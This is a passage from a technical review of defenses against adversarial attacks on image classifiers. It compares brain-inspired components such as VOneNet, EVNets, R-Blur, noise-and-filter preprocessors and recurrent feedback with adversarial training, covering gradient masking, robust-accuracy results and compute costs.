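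Two controls used mismatched scans, so the network learned the predicted response to a different picture, and a third used random targets. None of the three resisted attacks noticeably better than the ordinary network, so adding a second task alone does not explain the gain.

The order of the regions is harder to interpret. TO came first, although it is sensitive to motion and not an obvious candidate for recognizing still objects. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it may have come first because it gave the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictions.

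None of the 16 networks compared was adversarially trained. The closest substitutes were five networks trained with strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that makes a network's output change more smoothly. At similar smoothness, the brain-matched networks better resisted perturbations computed on the ordinary network. This is weak evidence of extra robustness, because perturbations transfer best between similar networks, and the brain-matched networks were less like the ordinary one.

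The main results also give accuracy under attack as a share of each network's clean accuracy, which hides any loss on clean pictures. The figures would look better than on full ImageNet anyway, because there are only 50 categories instead of 1,000. The study gives good evidence that matching the scans helps, but no evidence that it works as well as adversarial training.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that a preference for coarse image detail explains only a modest part of the gain. It also cites earlier work in which a network given only the coarse structure of human responses, such as which groups of pictures produce similar responses, showed a similar pattern of robustness, so precise recordings may be unnecessary here too.

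### Attacks on monkey neurons

All of these studies assume that the brain's responses are more stable than a network's. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this by attacking neurons in a monkey's IT cortex. For each of 21 recording sites they measured

s(ε) = average over pictures x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

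where r is the site's firing rate and σ the standard deviation of its responses to different clean pictures. A value of 1 means that the worst perturbation changes the response about as much as switching to another picture typically does. The same formula works for a unit in an artificial network, so the two can be compared directly.

Nobody can compute gradients through a monkey, so the team attacked a model of the neurons and improved it over six days:

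1. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and gave it one output for each of the 21 sites, connected at first with random weights.
2. They used PGD on this model to find perturbations that should change each site's response the most.
3. They showed the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures for a tenth of a second each and recorded the responses.
4. They trained the model to predict these recordings and repeated the process the next day with new pictures.

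At an L2 budget of 1, the perturbations from the last day changed the responses 2.7 times as much as those from the second day. People asked to spot perturbations of that size were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last feature layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two networks adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3. The true gap between the IT sites and the adversarially trained networks is probably larger. The attack on the networks was white-box, with 100 random starts, while the attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect model and could only underestimate the neurons' sensitivity.

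The perturbations could also reverse a site's apparent category preference. At an average L2 budget of 4, a perturbed picture from a site's least preferred category, such as dogs, produced as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred category. At a budget of 10, it produced a stronger response than natural pictures from any category.

If single neurons are this sensitive, a network whose units copied them perfectly would be far more robust than an ordinary network, but its units would be no more stable than those in an adversarially trained one. The gains from matching mouse V1 are far below this limit, although they were found in a different species and brain area and with a different measure. Matching could therefore improve, but on this evidence copying neurons one by one is unlikely to beat adversarial training.

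The argument depends on single units. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) object in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that stable units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable system. Guo and colleagues designed each perturbation to change the response at one site. If the brain identifies a dog from the joint activity of many neurons, a change in one neuron's response may not affect the identification. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey still saw a dog, which seems likely, but the experiment did not test this.

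Guo and colleagues offer two explanations: primate vision may be less robust than people think, or the brain may correct such errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area. The correct explanation determines what a network can gain from matching brain activity. A loss that compares whole patterns of activity, as Li and colleagues' does, might capture a correction made across the IT population, but no loss based on IT recordings could capture one made in a later area.

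Training on predicted rather than recorded responses may further limit the robustness a network gains. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that networks fitted to predict human brain responses are easy to fool, even when they predict responses to unaltered pictures accurately. A network trained to match such a predictor on unaltered pictures may never learn how stable the real neurons are when a picture changes slightly.

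Adversarial training also does not reliably make a network more like a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT, and found them no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks. In V1, however, Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted neurons' responses best.

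Reznik and colleagues found a similar mismatch in behavior. They generated pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed and asked people to choose between the two answers. None of the four classifiers used to make the pictures predicted people's choices better than chance when it was one of the two. Their average had to be near 50%, because each choice matched only one of the two classifiers. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

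## Combining brain-inspired components with adversarial training

Adversarial training changes how a network learns, while most brain-inspired defenses change its architecture or its input, so a designer can use both. Few papers test whether the gains add up. The main studies of VOneNet, EVNets, R-Blur and the sparse-coding front ends compare these defenses with adversarial training instead of combining the two. Su and Kempe, for example, compared a VOneBlock network with a separate adversarially trained one, and Bakiskan and colleagues trained their front end only on clean images. EVNets have been combined with PRIME, but PRIME doesn't use adversarial examples, so this doesn't show whether adversarial training would help. Ensemble Everything Everywhere has been combined with light adversarial training, but that combination has been tested only against the original, weak attack.

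The most detailed test comes from Stalder and colleagues, who applied random noise and repeated smoothing to the inputs of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Their preprocessor has only loose links to biology and does not model the brain. The smoothing preserves shapes, which people rely on, and early visual neurons are noisy. The test is relevant to brain-inspired defenses because retinal and cortical front ends also apply noise and smoothing, and noise gave VOneNet and R-Blur most of their resistance to attack.

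### Noise and bilateral filtering

The preprocessor first adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.032 to every number in the picture. The standard deviation is about 0.18, or 46 brightness levels, nearly six times the attacker's budget of 8/255. It then applies a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of its neighborhood:

filtered(p) = (1/W) · Σ_q I(q) · G_s(‖p − q‖) · G_r(|I(p) − I(q)|)

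Here I(q) is the value of neighboring pixel q, and W makes the weights add up to 1. The weight G_s falls with distance, and G_r falls with the difference in color. In most of the filters, G_r has a width of 0.05, so a neighbor that differs by 13 brightness levels gets about 61% of the pixel's own weight, and one that differs by 51 levels gets almost none. The filter therefore smooths the inside of a surface and leaves its edges sharp.

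Stalder and colleagues apply the filter many times in a row because repetition made networks more robust. They also repeat it more often in use than in training, for example 50 times instead of 10.

### Why noise and smoothing might stop different attacks

The argument for combining brain-inspired components with adversarial training is geometric. Each CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the perturbation budget defines a ball of radius r around it. Part of that ball is an adversarial region, where the network gives a wrong answer although a person would still see the original object. Stalder and colleagues hold the volume of this region fixed and ask which shape would harm each defense most.

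An ideal filter leaves clean pictures unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. If it halves deviations, an attack at distance r ends up at r/2, so it succeeds only if the adversarial region reaches that close to the picture. With a limited volume, the region can do this only as a thin filament. A successful attack can exist if

V > r · (1 − λ) · S

where V is the region's volume, λ the smallest factor by which the filter multiplies a deviation, and S the cross-section of the thinnest filament that the curvature of the network's decision boundary allows.

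Noise moves the attacked picture in a random direction. If the region of misclassified pictures is a thin filament, noise nearly always moves the picture out of it, and the attack fails. If the region is a thick ball around the attacked picture, most noisy copies stay inside it and the attack succeeds. A filter works worst against a filament and best against a ball at the edge of the attack budget, the reverse of noise. To defeat both defenses, the region must be thick and close to the original picture, which requires more volume. Adversarial training reduces that volume, so the three defenses could in principle complement one another.

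This argument is a reason to try the combination, but it doesn't show how large the gain will be. It treats the filter as linear, which is reasonable only for small deviations, and the noise is large. Its typical Euclidean length over a whole CIFAR-10 picture is 9.9, while perturbations within 8/255 have a length of at most 1.7. Real filters also alter clean pictures. Stalder and colleagues did not measure the shape of any adversarial region, and they describe their conclusions about shape as qualitative and untested.

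### Results without adversarial training

The team first trained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 without attacks. The tests used an L∞ budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. The filters ran ten times unless the table gives another number.

| Preprocessor | Clean | Auto-PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps, two averaged gradients | L2 budget of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
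| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Filters, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |
| Noise, then filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Noise, then filters (50 in use) | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% | 65.1% |
| None, fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.6% |

Under the averaged-gradient attack, filters alone add 1.0 point to accuracy and noise alone adds 11.8, but together they add 18.7. Stalder and colleagues call this a supralinear gain and found one for most of their attacks, though not for L2. Combining the two lowers clean accuracy by 6.6 points, less than the 11.5-point sum of their separate losses.

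The best preprocessor is about as accurate as fast adversarial training under 10-step Auto-PGD, but 9.5 points less accurate under the stronger attack, which takes more steps and averages two gradients. Averaging explains only part of the preprocessor's drop, because the fast-trained network has no noise to average out and still loses 7.8 points, probably because of the extra steps. Averaging only two gradients is a weak test of a defense with this much noise (Dapello and colleagues averaged 10 for VOneNet), so the preprocessor's true accuracy is probably below 30.8%.

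On ten ImageNet categories, with a perturbation budget of about 4/255, the combined gain no longer exceeded the sum of the separate gains. Filters raised accuracy under averaged gradients from 11.5% to 28.1%, noise raised it to 36.1%, and noise followed by filters raised it to 37.1%. Since results varied by about three points between runs, adding filters to the noise gave no measurable improvement. The team suspects that each method was already close to the most that either could achieve, but the result also shows that the benefit of combining them depends on the dataset.

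### Adding the preprocessor to adversarially trained networks

For the main test, the team trained WideResNets with TRADES, ten-step PGD and synthetic images. A WRN-28-4 is 28 layers deep and four times the standard width. The networks without the preprocessor are deterministic, so averaging gradients would not change their results, and their ordinary AutoAttack accuracy can serve as the baseline for both attacks. In the table, "10/50" means 10 filters during training and 50 at inference, and each arrow points from the result without the preprocessor to the result with it.

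| Network and filters | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaged gradients | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 10/50 | 87.44% → 86.32% | 58.28% → 67.24% | 62.36% | 46% |
| WRN-28-10, 10/50 | 88.96% → 87.70% | 61.60% → 68.56% | 63.68% | 30% |
| WRN-28-10, 20/80 | 88.96% → 88.24% | 61.60% → 69.60% | 67.2% | 70% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training, 20/80 | 90.12% → 90.52% | 64.40% → 73.08% | 70.9% | 75% |
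| WRN-82-12, 20/100 | 93.04% → 90.12% | 71.41% → 74.32% | 73.00% | 55% |

For WRN-28-4, the preprocessor appears to add 8.96 points of accuracy under attack, but only 4.08 remain when the attack averages gradients. More than half of the apparent gain arose because the original attack followed noisy gradients. The preprocessor also lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about one picture in five is adversarial.

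More of the gain remains with 20/80 filters than with 10/50 filters. The extra smoothing may remove more of the perturbation, or it may make the gradients worse in a way that averaging cannot repair, since they have to pass through 80 filters in a row. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter causes some gradient masking. They designed an attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients on the filtered image alone. The preprocessor still helped against this attack at the standard budget, but its large advantage at bigger budgets mostly disappeared. They therefore attribute that advantage, and the similar one under L2 attacks, to gradient masking.

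The custom attack is also limited: it runs for only 10 steps and treats the filtered clean picture as the average of all filtered noisy ones, which would be exact for a linear filter but is only approximate for a bilateral one. The preprocessor added at least 5.5 points at the standard budget under each separate attack the team ran on the WRN-28 networks. On WRN-28-4, the gain was only 4.08 points under AutoAttack with averaging, so the custom attack was not the strongest one available.

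### The leaderboard claim and the savings in computation

With the preprocessor, WRN-82-12 scores 74.32% under AutoAttack, 0.6 points above the much larger WRN-94-16. Stalder and colleagues rank it second on AutoAttack and third overall, but they made this ranking themselves because RobustBench excludes randomized models. Third is the fairer rank, since the model scores 73.00% under averaged gradients, below both WRN-94-16 (73.71%) and its MeanSparse version (73.10%). Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points below that of WRN-94-16.

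These gaps are too small to rank the three models reliably, because sampling error is about 0.9 points either way even with all 10,000 test images. The team reports no standard deviations for the WideResNets because adversarial training takes so long. That is understandable for WRN-82-12, which took 20 days on eight GPUs, but WRN-28-4 took about seven hours on four GPUs, so the team could have trained it several times.

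The WRN-82-12 comparison is also weakened by its baseline, which comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who used three times as much synthetic data. When Stalder and colleagues trained baselines with published settings, they got slightly lower accuracy than the original papers and could not explain why. Both differences probably put the preprocessor at a disadvantage. The WRN-28 comparisons are fairer because the same team trained both versions on the same data.

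The team claims that WRN-82-12 with the preprocessor needs only about 35% of the training computation of the best earlier network, WRN-94-16. The saving should be larger, because WRN-82-12 has about half the parameters and trained for 3,000 epochs instead of 10,000. One forward pass takes 51.8 billion operations, and a TRADES update takes 27 times as many for each picture. Over 150 million training examples, this comes to 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, at most 21% of the more than 10²¹ used for WRN-94-16. The 35% figure seems to result from mixing up logarithm bases. The team's trend line of accuracy against computation matches their networks only if the logarithms are to base 10, but their formula for converting back to operations uses base e.

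Most of this saving comes from using a smaller network and a shorter training run. With the same number of epochs and no preprocessor, WRN-82-12 reaches 71.41%, so the preprocessor adds only 1.6 points under the stronger attack. The longer-trained WRN-28-10 is a better measure of the preprocessor's own contribution. With the preprocessor, it reaches 70.9% under averaged gradients, half a point less than the plain WRN-82-12, after about a sixth of the computation. Its clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower. A preprocessor with 50 filters adds only about 1% to a forward pass of WRN-28-4.

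### Recurrent generative feedback

Signals in the visual cortex also travel backward, from later areas to earlier ones. One theory, the Bayesian brain hypothesis, holds that the brain uses an internal model of the world to interpret what the eyes send it. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a convolutional network on this idea, called CNN-F, and combined it with adversarial training. It works as follows:

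1. The network computes early features of the picture and uses them to score each category.
2. A feedback path runs from the scores back toward the input and generates the early features that such an object should produce.
3. The network moves its early features part of the way toward the generated ones, by h + η(g − h), where h is the current features, g the generated ones and η the step size.
4. It classifies the picture again from the new features and can repeat the cycle.

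The feedback could reinforce a wrong first guess. To limit this, the feedback starts from the scores for all categories, not just the winning label.

During adversarial training, the network learns to classify both clean and attacked pictures and to turn the features of an attacked picture back into those of the clean one. The training attack is seven-step PGD on the first forward pass. The CIFAR-10 test used a WideResNet-40-2 with two feedback cycles and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The network's prediction can come from the last cycle or from the average of its scores over all cycles.

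| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With feedback, last cycle | With feedback, averaged cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD on the whole network | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the whole network | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |

Feedback adds about 6.5 points when comparing the lowest figure for each network, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. This gain is well above the variation between runs (0.5 to 1.3 points). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, the gain was only 1.3 to 2.5 points at a budget of 0.1.

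Some results suggest that the attack on CNN-F was too weak. PGD on the whole network should do at least as well as PGD on the first pass, because it takes the feedback into account, but it does worse. Huang and colleagues explain that some of the network's operations have no exact gradient and that unrolling the cycles makes the network very deep. PGD also loses most of its usual advantage over SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. SPSA leaves accuracy 24 points higher than PGD does on the plain network, but only 2 to 4 points higher on the whole feedback network. Huang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and a better attack might remove part of the gain.

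The loss function may explain another part of the difference in robustness between CNN-F and the plain network. The plain network was trained only on attacked images, while CNN-F was also trained on clean images and to match the features of the two. TRADES also uses a matching term and often improves robustness without any feedback. Training a plain network with a similar matching term would have shown how much the feedback itself contributes.

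### Gabor filters

None of these studies trained a complete VOneNet adversarially, but *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) tested its main component. The method replaces up to the first three layers of a network with Gabor filters like those in the VOneBlock. Unlike VOneNet, it learns the filters' widths and stripe frequencies during training and adds no noise. An extra loss term favors filters that amplify small input changes less.

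The combined version used free adversarial training at 8/255, with eight repeats of each batch. The table gives accuracy under attack at that budget:

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training alone | With Gabor layers and the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 19.24% | 22.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 41.95% | 44.02% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 13.48% | 13.62% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 18.49% | 19.41% |

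Combining brain-inspired components with adversarial training yields gains of 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and less than a point on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gains are too small to treat as an effect, because there are no repeated runs to show that they are reliable.

Without adversarial training, the same changes seemed to help much more, raising VGG-16's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 from 18.46% to 26.64%, again at 8/255. But an ordinary VGG-16 should have almost no accuracy left at that budget, and one of the paper's other ordinary networks scored higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, which cannot happen under a sound attack. The attack evidently failed on some of the networks, so the smaller gains on top of adversarial training are more credible.

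### Competition between units

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), each layer of a ResNet-18 passes on only its largest activations, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero, a selection similar to the sparse autoencoder's. The stated purpose is to destroy the gradients that white-box attacks need, not to imitate biology. The gradients are disrupted because a tiny change in the picture can abruptly change which activations are kept.

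The CIFAR-10 tests combined this selection with three kinds of adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Each arrow goes from the ordinary network's result to the result of the network that keeps the top 10%.

| Training | Clean | Lowest accuracy over all attacks | Attack transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.5% → 78.9% | 43.6% → 50.7% | 71.0% → 73.4% |
| TRADES | 79.7% → 76.6% | 49.8% → 55.0% | 70.6% → 72.3% |
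| Free | 82.6% → 78.4% | 41.6% → 49.1% | 73.4% → 72.3% |

Selection appears to raise accuracy under attack by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, and it lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 4.6 points. Switching a plain network's loss function to TRADES has about the same effect as adding selection to PGD training. The plain network with TRADES reaches 79.7% clean accuracy and 49.8% under attack, compared with 78.9% and 50.7% for the network with selection and PGD training.

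The last column casts further doubt on the gain, which averages only 1 point against transferred attacks. These attacks use no gradients from the target network, so the destroyed gradients cannot weaken them. Transferred attacks are weak in general, so the smaller gain does not prove that the rest is gradient masking. Stronger evidence comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which attacked this defense with smoothed gradient estimates and cut its robust accuracy to near zero.

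### When noise weakens the training attack

Adversarial training works only if the training attack finds harmful perturbations. If a noisy component interferes with that attack, the network trains on images that are barely adversarial. Its clean accuracy will then look unusually good, because it avoids most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training usually causes. Ordinary PGD will also overestimate its robustness, because the component interferes with that attack too.

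*Adv-BNN* (2018) shows the effect clearly without any biology. It describes an adversarially trained network that samples its weights from a distribution each time it runs. Random weights alone gave no protection, but with adversarial training they seemed to improve robustness greatly. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) attacked the network again with averaged gradients, then trained a new version on averaged-gradient attacks. The test used STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories.

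| Network | Clean | PGD at 0.035 | Averaged PGD at 0.035 | Averaged PGD at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, no random weights | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% |
| Random weights, ordinary PGD in training | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Random weights, averaged PGD in training | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Random weights seemed to add 7 points at the smaller budget, but averaging removed the entire gain. Training with the stronger attack restored a small lead, though Zimmermann warns that this may only reflect the choice of training settings. Training this way also lowered clean accuracy from 59.9% to 53.2%, about the level of the network without random weights, so the earlier advantage on clean images probably came from weak training attacks.

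The same pattern appears on a larger scale in Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*. Their units compete in small groups, and a random draw picks one winner from each group, with better odds for units that respond more strongly. Only the winner passes on its response. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at the standard settings:

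| Test at 8/255 | Ordinary units | Random competition |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.41% | 92.26% |
| 20-step PGD | 55.78% | 84.3% |
| AutoAttack | not given | 82.60% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with 20 averaged gradients | not given | 79.00% |

Taken at face value, 79.00% would beat WRN-94-16 by more than 5 points, without its 300 million synthetic images. Panousis and colleagues see the small drop when the attack averages gradients as evidence that the robustness is real. But clean accuracy also rises by 7 points, and by 13 in the narrowest network they tried, although the training is supposedly the same. More likely, the random draws disrupted the attack in both training and testing. Averaging 20 gradients may not be enough when every layer involves random choices, and the attack also has to replace each all-or-nothing choice with a smooth approximation. An attack adapted to the competition would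 be a better test.

Adding noise can even make an adversarially trained network less robust, as Popovic and colleagues found with noisy weights. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking hampers the PGD attack they train with. They suggest training with their custom attack instead, which takes about as much computation as PGD because it needs no averaging.

The obstacle is more serious for most noisy brain-inspired networks, which have no such shortcut. Averaging ten gradients at each of ten attack steps would increase the compute for each weight update from 23 forward passes to 203. Sparse coding has a similar problem even without noise. To attack their sparse-coding front end properly, Bakiskan and colleagues ran 40 steps from each of 100 random starting points, or 4,000 gradient computations per picture. A ten-step training attack from one starting point would miss many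 of the perturbations that this search finds.

### When the two defenses do the same work

Even with a sound training attack, the gains from the two methods may overlap. Under averaged gradients, Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor adds 6.5 points of robust accuracy to the longer-trained WRN-28-10 but only 1.6 to WRN-82-12. Their trend lines for networks with and without it would meet at about 88% robust accuracy, although that is far beyond anything they trained. They suggest that robust accuracy may have a ceiling near 90%, which leaves less room for improvement, or that large adversarially trained networks may learn much the same smoothing on their own. In the second case, the preprocessor would mainly speed up training.

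In VOneNet's results on corruptions, the VOneBlock and adversarial training help with many of the same types and do worst on the same ones, which also suggests some overlap. Both may make a network ignore some of the same fine detail. If so, combining them would bring less than the sum of their separate gains and might make their shared weaknesses worse.

Combining brain-inspired components with adversarial training is more promising for attacks that adversarial training alone doesn't protect well against. For example, the tilted exponential layer of Puranik and colleagues made an adversarially trained network less accurate under the L∞ attack used in training but much more accurate under L1 attacks.

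## Compute costs in training and in use

Adversarial training needs extra computation only during training. Most brain-inspired defenses train on unattacked images with close to the usual amount of computation, but need extra computation for every prediction.

This section measures compute in forward passes of the ordinary network. For each picture, a prediction takes one pass, an ordinary training update takes the equivalent of three, and an update with a ten-step attack takes the equivalent of 23. Few papers on brain-inspired defenses report run times, so most of the multiples below are estimates from operation counts. Actual speed also depends on the hardware and software.

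Adversarial training adds no computation per prediction as long as the architecture stays the same, but the strongest adversarially trained networks are large. Even an adversarially trained ResNet-101 needs almost twice as much computation per prediction as a ResNet-50.

### Counting the VOneBlock's operations

Nearly all the computation in a convolutional network consists of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. A ResNet-50 performs roughly 4 billion of them to classify a 224 × 224 image.

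The VOneBlock moves its filters four pixels at a time, which gives a grid of 56 × 56, or 3,136 positions. At each position, a filter covers 25 × 25 pixels of one color channel and needs 625 multiply-adds. For 512 filters, the total is

512 × 625 × 3,136 ≈ 1.0 billion

This counts one filter per cell, but each of the 256 complex cells combines two filters. With 256 filters for the simple cells and 512 for the complex cells, the total is about 1.5 billion.

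The other changes to the network almost cancel out. The VOneBlock replaces a first layer that needed about 0.12 billion multiply-adds, but it is followed by a new trainable layer that compresses 512 channels to 64 and needs about 0.10 billion. The noise adds little, at 1.6 million random numbers per picture. The VOneBlock therefore adds between 25% and 38% to the compute needed for a prediction.

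A straightforward program could need far more multiplications. Standard convolution routines apply each filter to all three color channels, so the easiest way to build a single-channel filter is to fill the other two channels with zeros. The computer still multiplies by those zeros, which triples the count. If the program also computes both filters of each pair for the simple cells, which need only one, the total reaches 6.0 billion. A prediction would then take 2.5 times as much computation as with a plain ResNet-50. The count for a released VOneNet depends on how its code stores and applies the filters.

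A smaller block would also reduce the computation. The VOneNet team tested blocks with 64 to 1,024 channels and found the highest accuracy under attack with 64 and 128. More channels helped on clean and corrupted pictures, and the team chose 512 as a compromise. A 64-channel block needs an eighth of the computation of a 512-channel one, or at most 5% of that of a ResNet-50, so someone concerned only with weak attacks could get the protection with little extra computation.

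### Training with fixed filters

During training, the backward pass normally computes two gradients for each layer. One shows how to change the layer's weights, and the other passes the error back to earlier layers. Each takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass.

In ordinary training, the VOneBlock needs no gradients for its weights or its input, because its weights are fixed and no trainable layer comes before it. It only has to run forward, which adds 1.0 to 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image to the roughly 12 billion in an ordinary ResNet-50 update, an increase of 8% to 13%. A trainable layer of the same size would add twice as much.

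Dapello and colleagues contrast their approach with adversarial training, which they call computationally expensive. The contrast is fair, but the VOneBlock adds some training overhead. With the 6.0-billion version of the filters, the overhead would be about 50%, still far below that of adversarial training with a ten-step attack. The team trained on one or two GPUs but doesn't list the hours in its training details.

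The saving in compute on the backward pass disappears during an attack, because the attacker has to compute gradients through the front end to the pixels. It would also disappear during adversarial training with a VOneBlock, for the same reason.

### EVNets

An EVNet adds the SubcorticalBlock, which has four channels but uses large filters at full resolution. In the version Piper and colleagues tested, the center-surround filters are 19 pixels wide for P cells and 33 for M cells, and the filters that measure nearby contrast are 43 and 69 pixels wide. Applying all these filters directly at each of the 50,176 pixel positions takes roughly 0.6 to 0.8 billion multiply-adds, depending on how many color channels each center-surround filter reads. The VOneBlock brings the total to 1.6 to 2.3 billion, or about 40% to 60% of the multiply-adds a ResNet-50 needs.

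Most of the SubcorticalBlock's computation is avoidable. Blurring along the rows and then along the columns gives the same result as applying a two-dimensional Gaussian filter in one pass. For the widest filter, this takes 138 multiply-adds per position instead of 4,761. Removing the VOneBlock would save more computation, and the EVNet without it has almost the same Robustness Score.

Piper and colleagues report that training took roughly three days on A40 GPUs. They don't say how many GPUs they used or give separate times for the EVNet and the plain ResNet-50, so the three-day figure doesn't show how much training time the front end adds. Adding PRIME doubles the number of epochs.

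Running an EVNet several times on the same picture and averaging the results reduces the effect of its noise. Averaging near the end of the network gave small gains on clean and corrupted pictures, but every extra run takes as much compute as a full prediction. Averaging just after the front end takes less compute, since only the front end has to run again, but it mostly lowered accuracy because the later layers had learned to work with noisy input.

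### R-Blur's five views

R-Blur adds little computation during training, when the network sees each picture from one random fixation point. Using a separate filter for every distance from that point would make the blurring slow, so Shah and Raj group similar levels of acuity and use one filter for each group.

A prediction with R-Blur takes at least five times the computation of an ordinary one, because the classifier processes five views of the picture. The gaze model, DeepGaze-III, also needs network features at each step, which Shah and Raj take from their R-Blur ResNet. The total is about ten times an ordinary prediction if the program computes those features separately from the classification, and closer to five times if it reuses them. The paper's main text gives no run times.

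The gaze model's added compute is hard to justify, since five preset points gave the same protection in the Ecoset-10 tests. A single central fixation would use a fifth of the compute of five points, but it gives less protection.

### The sparse autoencoder

Bakiskan and colleagues estimate that a backward pass through their defense takes 5.4 times as much compute as one through the plain classifier, mainly because the decoder has so many filters. They calculated this to compare the compute needed for attacks and give no matching figure for the forward pass. If the forward pass also takes 5.4 times as much, a prediction that averages ten runs takes as much compute as 54 predictions by the plain classifier.

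Averaging raised clean accuracy by up to 5%, but a simpler encoder may make it unnecessary. One version keeps only the largest coefficient of each patch and drops nothing at random, so every run gives the same answer. It reached 81.48% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 39.42% under the strongest attack, about the same as the main version. A single run therefore seems to work just as well with a tenth of the computation.

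Learning the dictionary for CIFAR-10 took 0.2 hours on a 40-core processor. On one GPU, training the decoder took 1.2 hours and training the classifier 1.5 hours. Bakiskan and colleagues give no times for their adversarially trained networks, but the training computation can be estimated from the number of passes. The autoencoder trained for 70 epochs at about 16 units per picture (3 × 5.4), and the PGD-trained network for 100 epochs at 23 units, so the autoencoder needed about half as much computation. If it runs ten times per prediction, its extra computation in use would cancel that saving after about 1.1 million predictions.

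### SAFER-AiD

Liu and colleagues give the clearest training times. Their reconstruction network took about 10 hours to train, and the controller that chooses glimpses took about 3 hours, both on one RTX 2080 GPU. They give a time of about 12 hours on four P100 GPUs for fast adversarial training of a ResNet-50. Their method therefore took about 13 GPU-hours, compared with about 48 for adversarial training, although the two types of GPU are not directly comparable.

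SAFER-AiD uses a classifier that is already trained, so its 13 hours do not include that training, while the 48 hours of adversarial training produce a complete classifier. But one trained front end works with any number of classifiers, and adversarial training must be repeated for each one, so the time saved grows with the number of classifiers.

The main text gives no inference time. Each prediction takes three runs of the reconstruction network, two of the controller and one of the classifier. The controller is a ResNet-18, which needs nearly half the computation of a ResNet-50 on a full-size image. Its two runs alone could almost double the computation needed for a prediction, depending on the input size.

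The table brings these estimates together. For the VOneBlock and EVNet, it assumes a program that skips unused color channels.

| Method | Training, relative to ordinary | Prediction, relative to ordinary | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 1.7× | 1× | about 48 GPU-hours (ResNet-50) |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 7.7× | 1× | none |
| VOneBlock | about 1.1× | 1.25–1.4× | none |
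| EVNet | 1.1–1.2× | 1.4–1.6× | about three days, number of GPUs not given |
| R-Blur | about 1×, plus blurring | 5–10× | none |
| Sparse autoencoder | up to 5.4× | about 54× | 2.7 GPU-hours, plus dictionary |
| SAFER-AiD | not known | more than 1× | about 13 GPU-hours, without classifier |

### The cost of testing

Averaging gradients greatly increases the computation needed to test noisy defenses, but adds none when they are used. Piper and colleagues computed 640 gradients per picture for each of twelve attacks on 5,000 pictures, or about 38 million gradients per network. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, which together take about twice the computation of a forward pass alone. Training for 50 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures processes 64 million pictures, each taking about three times the computation of a forward pass. Excluding the front end's computation,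 the test needed about 40% as much computation as the training.

The standard attack on the sparse autoencoder took 3.5 hours on CIFAR-10, longer than training the decoder and classifier. Bakiskan and colleagues also tried attacks that needed more computation, increasing one setting at a time. With 100 steps instead of 20, accuracy fell from 39.53% to 38.93%, and with ten starting points instead of one, it fell from 39.53% to 39.38%. The small drop with ten starting points makes it less likely that adding more would lower the autoencoder's accuracy as much as it did for the group's later front end.

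The compute needed to attack a model can leave gaps in the evidence. Piper and colleagues did not attack the EVNets that average several runs, because each attack step already needs many runs and combining the two would have been impractical.

### When does a front end use up its savings?

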